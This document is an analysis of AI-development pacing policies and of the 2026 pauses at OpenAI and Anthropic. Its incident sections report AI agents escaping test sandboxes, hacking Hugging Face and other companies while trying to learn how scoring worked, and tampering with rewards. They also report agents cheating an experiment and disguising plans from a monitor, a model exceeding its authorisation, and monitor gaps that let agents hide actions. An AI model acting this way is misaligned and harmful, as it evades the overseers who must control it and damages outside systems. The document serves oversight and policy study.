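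Even a cap on research's share of computing power would allow research to grow as the company bought more chips. If total computing power doubled every year, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of the total would be back at its old amount of research computing in just over two years. Westover suggests a limit of 10% of a company's spending at the end of 2026, which would avoid this if the amount stayed fixed.

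The AI Futures Project's version instead sets minimums for other uses, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. Setting the customer share at 100% would amount to a pause on frontier training. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data, since otherwise they could get research done through their customers. The essay on slowdown design has a third version, with a hard limit on total research computing, a tax that rises as a company approaches that limit, and a separate limit on single training runs to guard against evasion. The hard limits are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, and the tax for social harms that grow gradually.

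Lifland says waiting periods also need compute records, because otherwise a company could use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Without such records, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to follow its own 14-day rule.

### Fixed intervals between releases

Regulators could instead require a minimum time between public releases. This would be much easier to enforce, since everyone can see a release, but companies could keep training and using better models internally. If time horizons double every four months, the time horizons of models released six months apart would differ by a factor of about 2.8, so the public would meet new abilities in larger steps.

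ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers holding models back longer for safety tests, and says this isn't pacing because it doesn't slow the growth of capability. The delay could still help the US keep its lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Holding each American model back for an extra six months would give Chinese developers less to learn from, so a release delay might be useful alongside a cap or a waiting period.

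### How much delay the rules might buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of how AI could speed up its own development to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Larsen and Dean call their estimate for the research cap rough.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
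|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
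| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. He assumes the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock's results are similar to Lifland's, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm it. If that model overstates how much AI speeds up AI research, the waiting periods would achieve less than the table suggests, though there would also be less acceleration to worry about.

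The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

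*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different, simpler model of compute limits, in which capability depends on computing power and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. In the example above, a doubling time of eight months instead of four would raise the 12-month trigger from 20 hours to 57, so safety staff could start later and still finish in time. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms is contestable, because it rules out a runaway in which AI keeps improving algorithms without more computing power.

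Gould and Bostock point out that none of the measures in Amodei's second essay would provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his first. The research cap comes closest. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US halted, so a year's delay could use up most of the American lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks that reducing risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement.

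### Conditions for resuming

A waiting period ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, but for other restrictions, somebody has to decide when the condition for lifting them has been met. Anthropic will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to start the delayed training run. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't audit either the standard or the original schedule. Pachocki would have the industry agree on a monitoring milestone, and Amodei would let a public agency set the safety thresholds.

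These conditions could be met, but the people who set them could also weaken them. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by thezvi, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this. A company that hasn't said what would make it stop probably hasn't worked out what should let it resume, since both depend on what it accepts as evidence of safety.

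The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much harder condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The statement doesn't specify who would declare a consensus or how many dissenting scientists could prevent one. Researchers disagree so widely about the danger that reaching one might take decades. This prohibition is still weaker than the permanent ban that Casar and Sanders proposed, which evidence of safety could not lift.

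Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. The pause could therefore end without any improvement in safety. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) rejects a full pause partly because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position.

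Some conditions for ending a pause can't be met during the pause. Researchers can test whether auditors find 95% of the flaws in existing models, but not in a much more capable model that nobody has built. If the rule requires proof about that future model, the pause will end only if someone waives the rule. A more workable condition would require good results on existing models and then allow a limited increase in capability before the next round of tests.

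The condition should also limit how fast a company may restart. During a long pause, companies can stockpile chips and data, and human researchers can keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement kept computing power from being used for capability research and then collapsed, progress could be very fast. If horizons doubled every two months after a restart instead of every four, the 12-month trigger would have to be set at 2.5 hours rather than 20.

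## Shifting people, money and compute to safety work

A pause in training gives safety researchers more time, but not more staff or compute. A company could halt a training run and leave its safety teams unchanged, or it could move half its researchers to safety and keep training with the rest. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capability also had to slow down so that prevention could keep up.

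A company that wants a rule for moving resources to safety work has three main options. It could reserve a fixed share for safety, such as 20% of its compute, whatever its models can do. It could raise the share as the gap between capability and oversight widens. Or it could wait for a trigger and then switch a whole team, or all of its AI research agents, to safety work.

### Promises of a fixed share

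The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

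Bengio and colleagues described spending a third of AI research and development budgets on safety as comparable to spending on capabilities, but did not estimate how much this would improve safety. The work they want funded includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A company could therefore spend the full third and still do little to oversee its most capable models.

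OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI already had, the pledged share of its total compute would shrink as the company bought more. If total compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 stock would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

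In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team responsible for this work the compute it was promised, citing people familiar with the team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established how much the team received, but the pledge didn't provide for an audit.

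Gan also cites a more recent figure from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. That share would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is rough, because a research budget also covers salaries, and some safety work, such as reviewing a safety case, needs people more than chips. That week may also not be typical. Jon Benton, who quit Anthropic around the start of September, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard.

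### Who gives up the resources

A company can take extra compute for safety from capability research or from customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two options, of which only the first delays more capable models. In his main scenario, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and takes 18 months to get from automating its programming to building an AI that outperforms top human experts. Halving the share for capability research would delay that AI by only about four months, because the company's total compute keeps growing.

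Gan assumes that half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn from the models customers use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% makes learning about 1.2 times as fast. If the company gave safety a third of its research compute, or about 18% of all its compute, learning would be 1.46 times as fast. Neither figure comes from data on real safety research, where returns could be much better or worse.

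In Gan's scenario, shifting compute from customer services to safety work lowers the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. He took the 75% from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, so these results aren't forecasts. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Letting the company cut capability research as well improves the main result by less than one percentage point.

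That last finding depends on how the company uses its compute. Capability research becomes the cheaper source of extra safety compute when it uses more than about 64% of the company's total. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so by Gan's reasoning Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

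He also finds that a company should spend more of its safety compute early, because knowledge gained early lowers all later risk. This is an argument against waiting for a trigger. But his main scenario assumes that lessons from weak models remain fully useful for strong ones, and Amodei doubts that. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to work on aligning that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If Amodei is right, a company should still build its tools and train its staff early, but some of the research is better left until stronger models exist.

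### Anthropic's transfers of staff

The clearest example of a large transfer began in early April 2026, when Anthropic's security team launched a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer.

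This resembles a full switch, except that Anthropic describes a judgement by its security team rather than a trigger set in advance. The team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's own use of AI agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling access.

Only part of the work counts as oversight. Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, tightened the isolated environments in which models run and improved its detection of unexpected behaviour on its machines. These measures help it monitor and control its models. Reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights protects against theft but doesn't help anyone understand a model. Reliability and privacy work mostly benefits customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150 worked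 on each, so counting all of them would overstate the safety work.

The transfer also slowed product development more than capabilities work, so in Gan's terms, most of the burden fell on customers. Product teams paused most new features. Anthropic does not say how many researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The work also missed an important weakness. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after reaching the internet through an outside company's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that it had overlooked evaluations in the spring effort, especially those run by third parties. More staff can fix the weaknesses a company has identified, but some of those staff need to spend their time looking for weaknesses it hasn't found.

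The transfer that Amodei announced in November is closer to what the gap rule requires. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following. This adds people to safety work and takes them away from capability work. We still cannot judge how large the change is without knowing how many people did each kind of work before.

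### What counts as safety work

Some alignment work also makes models more useful. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and also makes it a better product. Anthropic's work on its training environments, the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, has both effects.

To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that let models earn rewards by cheating. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox, attack simulated outside systems and tamper with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Finding and repairing such environments is therefore safety work. It probably also improves capability, because a model that can't cheat has to learn the task.

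Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on work that only improves safety, 15% on work that improves both safety and capability, and 75% on work that only improves capability. Its safety share is 10% if an auditor leaves out the mixed work and 25% if the auditor includes it. The company would meet a 20% requirement only if the mixed work counted. Larsen and Dean would count all the mixed work as capability research, which makes cheating harder but discourages useful alignment work.

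Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. If it does, the loss depends on the size of this side effect, which the regulator may not know. Companies also have reasons to define safety work broadly. For example, safety work is exempt from Anthropic's waiting period, and safetywashing can make an ordinary capability gain look like a return on safety spending.

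Auditors could reduce the problem by reporting mixed work separately. They could also check results, such as whether a company's staff find more of the flaws planted in a fixed set of models than they did before. If a company spent a third of its budget on safety work and its staff found no more flaws, it would have met its spending target without improving its oversight.

### Switching AI labour to safety

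Moving a pretraining engineer to interpretability can take months of retraining, but a company can give its AI agents a new task in minutes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how useful this would be by having agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

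For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They couldn't see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or keep a method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

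The score on each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, much like the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong research. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would have scored one half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests, which is zero if there is no improvement on any one test, so they could not do well by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

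For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a test that the agents had never optimised for. They generally reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for every behaviour, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison is better evidence of how cheaply agents can search than of how good their ideas are. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips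 used for training.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten behaviours in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on a simulated audit, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had used this kind of audit to choose between versions, so the 65% may be too high. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

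A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results support switching some AI labour to safety when a trigger goes off, particularly to correct behaviour that researchers can already measure, but they provide less support for switching all of it. Much of the capability-oversight gap consists of problems without a reliable test, such as how to supervise a model more capable than its overseers, and Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded such problems. Improving a model's behaviour on a test also doesn't make the test more reliable.

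*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong with harder problems even if the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging it. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to check. The agents could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor their supervisors notice, which would make the company more confident without making it safer. A company that multiplies its AI safety research by ten therefore needs many more people who can check it, or it will have to accept work that nobody has checked properly.

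Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to slow down as the problems get harder. If an experiment takes 30 minutes, researchers can make dozens of attempts, one after another, in two days. If a failure appears only when a model has worked on a project for three days, they can fit in about 120 attempts a year. Extra chips let them run more experiments at once, but that doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

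### When extra resources close the gap

The earlier invented example, in which capability is 10 points above the safe level and grows by 15 points a year against 10, can show the difference this makes. Suppose the company has 100 units of research resources, with 90 in capability and 10 in safety, and both kinds of research have square-root returns:

yearly growth in capability = 15 × √(capability units / 90)

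yearly growth in the safe level = 10 × √(safety units / 10)

The right-hand column of the table also assumes that some experiments have to wait for others, so the safe level can't rise by more than 12 points a year however much the company spends.

| Safety's share | Growth in capability | Growth in the safe level | What happens to the 10-point gap | What happens with the 12-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
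| 10% | 15.0 | 10.0 | Widens by 5 points a year | Widens by 5 points a year |
| 20% | 14.1 | 14.1 | Stays the same | Widens by 2.1 points a year |
| 33% | 12.9 | 18.3 | Closes in 1.9 years | Widens by 0.9 points a year |
| 50% | 11.2 | 22.4 | Closes in 11 months | Closes in 12 years |
| 100% | 0 | 31.6 | Closes in 4 months | Closes in 10 months |

Without the limit on how much safety research can use productively, giving it a third of the resources closes the gap while capability keeps growing at 86% of its old rate. With the limit, safety research can use only 14.4 units productively, and any more helps only by taking resources away from capability research. If the company took the extra units from customer services instead, capability would keep growing by 15 points a year, and the gap would widen by at least 3 points a year however many units it moved to safety.

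A safety share that rises with the gap may also fail to close it. Suppose a 20% share holds the gap steady, and the rule sets the share at 10% plus one percentage point for every point of the gap. A gap of 10 points then produces a 20% share, so the gap stays at 10 points indefinitely, even without the limit. If the rule adds two percentage points per point instead, the gap narrows to 5 points and then stops, because the share has fallen back to 20%. To close the gap, the rule has to start from 20% or keep raising the share for as long as any gap remains. The rule also depends on a measurement of the gap that nobody has, and a company that controlled the measurement could lower its required safety share by reporting a small gap.

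A full switch closes the gap fastest, but the four-month estimate is optimistic because it assumes everyone who moves is immediately useful. If the company then returns to a 10% share, the gap reopens, as it did after the hypothetical pause. Keeping a 20% share after the switch would prevent that, provided the limit doesn't apply.

With the limit, the company has to hold capability growth to 12 points a year, so it must cut capability research from 90 units to about 58. Safety research can use only 14.4 units, so the remaining 28 would do more good serving customers than in either kind of research. A developer can get some idea of whether it has reached such a limit by doubling the resources for one safety problem and seeing whether results arrive sooner.

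## Pauses and delays at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on frontier models at least seven times between July and November 2026. Most of the halts followed a model's escape from a test or training environment, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Under the gap rule, each halt would have begun when measurements of capability and oversight crossed limits set in advance, and ended when oversight had caught up.

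| Company and date | What stopped | What prompted it | Rule set beforehand | How long | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some tool use in research, then some reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face | None announced | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning | Incident |
| Anthropic, July–August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Three intrusions during tests | None announced | Several weeks for the training environments | Incident |
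| OpenAI, August | Astra work that fell short of new security standards | Possible Critical cyber ability | Critical threshold | Until each workload met the standards | Threshold |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's possible rating | Critical threshold, in part | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | A rule for pausing the affected activity | 11 days | Incident |
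| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | None announced | Release cancelled | Precaution |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A wish for higher standards | None announced | At least six weeks | Precaution |

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack

In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that they escaped the test environment through a previously unknown bug while trying to get the answers. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some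 1,200 agents joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a limited way of executing code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff attacked the company's research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

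Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, but the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI also began to redesign its networks so that a break-in at one service would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

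A company can make many of these changes in a few weeks, but evidence of alignment takes longer to gather. OpenAI therefore kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and studied their behaviour. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The August post gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell how demanding a standard the smaller runs had met.

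OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and early signs that Astra might be a Critical cyber risk. Because both arose within a few weeks, this case can't show whether the capability rating alone would have stopped the largest run.

### Anthropic's halt in the summer

Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found the three intrusions that the company reported on 30 July, according to KTVU. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post on alignment and security that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

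Stopping the evaluations prevented more accidents of the same kind, but a company that suspends evaluations while it continues other training knows less about its models as they improve. Pausing the riskier training environments at the same time reduced this problem, because those environments could have made Claude better at hacking while nobody outside the company was testing it.

### The Critical rating and the release of Astra

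On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it required its strictest security for all work involving the model. Work that met the new standard continued, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the pause temporarily favoured safety research over capability research without requiring anyone to change jobs.

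This is the clearest example from 2026 of a published capability threshold stopping work. It also shows the drawback of a late trigger. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in April 2025 without specifying the safeguards it would require. Sixteen months later, it had a model that might be at that level and was still designing and building those safeguards. It defined new network rules within weeks, but it could not expect to invent a better way of checking alignment that quickly.

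OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. The company's framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

These restrictions make it harder for customers to misuse Astra, but they do much less to address possible misalignment in the model itself, and nothing to address the decline in its monitorability. Apollo's tests had provided no substantial evidence on whether the model was misaligned. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for either problem, so neither prevented the release.

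### The September pause

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Under the alert rule from August, staff were expected to pause the affected activity if they could not rule out a serious breach. OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The wider pause made sense because other environments might have had the same error.

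To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They used these weaknesses to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, and also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting models down. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

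The exercise was useful because the attackers had abilities similar to those of the models OpenAI needed to contain. But OpenAI's main assurance was only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which leaves open whether agents could hide an escape that took more effort. The test also depended on the agents trying their hardest, and OpenAI had already concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that was deliberately holding back.

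The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

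The grounds for resuming were therefore mostly about security, which was reasonable because a security failure had caused the pause. But 11 days of security work did not make Astra's reasoning easier to read or its alignment tests more trustworthy, so we can infer little from the pause about how long it would take to close the larger gap between capability and oversight.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

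On 28 September, with training still paused, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, said that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI released the original Astra when outside tests of its alignment were inconclusive, but later held back GPT-6.1 when internal tests showed bad behaviour. The two decisions seem to fit a rule that stops work when someone shows that a model is dangerous better than one that requires the developer to show that it is safe.

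The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a finished product because of its own tests. But it did not delay a more capable model for long. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra was tied for first on Epoch's index with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Outsiders would need results from the same tests on both OpenAI models to know whether the company had fixed the fault or only moved on to the next version.

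### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic postponed pretraining, so unlike in all the earlier cases, the company acted before the model existed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic is also building highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Improving security before pretraining makes sense because there are weights to steal as soon as training begins.

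Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. Security progress is fairly easy to check, because an auditor could establish whether the new clusters are working, who can enter them and whether a team of hired attackers can get the weights out. It is much less clear what alignment progress would satisfy Anthropic, especially since it can't test a model it hasn't trained. If the clusters are ready in January and the alignment results are ambiguous, Anthropic will be under pressure to treat the security work as enough.

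The company's finances add to that pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. A decision in January to extend the delay would be stronger evidence of this than the first six weeks, because the company would then know more about how much revenue or lead it was losing.

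The press disagrees about how much Anthropic stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, as do Lotz and Daily Sabah. The training delay is the better-supported account. A release pause would affect customers immediately, whereas a pretraining delay affects them only months later, when the next model would have been ready.

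### Google and Meta

Google and Meta had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a mistake in the setup of a test by the security firm Irregular. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

That four-month interval shows a weakness in pauses that depend on incidents. If a company doesn't notice or disclose an incident, outsiders can't press for a pause. Even OpenAI waited until the victim had detected the July attack before announcing its role in it. A capability threshold has its own problems, but it can trigger a pause before anyone is hacked.

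Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI ended its pause and resumed training, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and restricted access to it at first. Restricting access to a model doesn't slow the development of the next one. But the announcement doesn't prove that Google ignored the call for pacing, since a company can pace its research and still announce a model it has finished. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

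Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back its own models when they need more work, without any agreement between companies. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic give this view some support, since both companies stopped voluntarily. But a company acting alone has to weigh any delay against what its rivals will do in the meantime.

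### What outsiders could check

The public can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has stopped training one. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lied, but a rival could have decided whether to join the pause based on false information.

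The public also depends on companies to decide which incidents deserve a pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and ITPro reports that California, in its lawsuit, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Only a few of these are known to have led to a halt. Many may have been trivial, but outsiders have no published severity scale to check OpenAI's choices against. Sometimes they can't identify the developer. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

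### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company could answer many of these questions. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving these evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems as well as it does. Even if that succeeds, both the evaluators and the company will still miss whatever the available methods can't detect.

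CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

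Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the top of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest tier, which covers narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval before publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

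Before these terms appeared, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The arrangement seems to work up to a point. METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, but METR could still publish a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company.

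### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. thezvi quotes terms that let METR sample versions of the model from different points in the run, read records of its training and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. The review could show whether OpenAI's evidence of alignment was reliable. It comes too late to affect OpenAI's August decision to let its largest planned run go ahead, but it could inform the next such decision.

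Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire's interpretability work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

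Apollo will publish two reports, and its agreement lets it explain publicly what it could not examine. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

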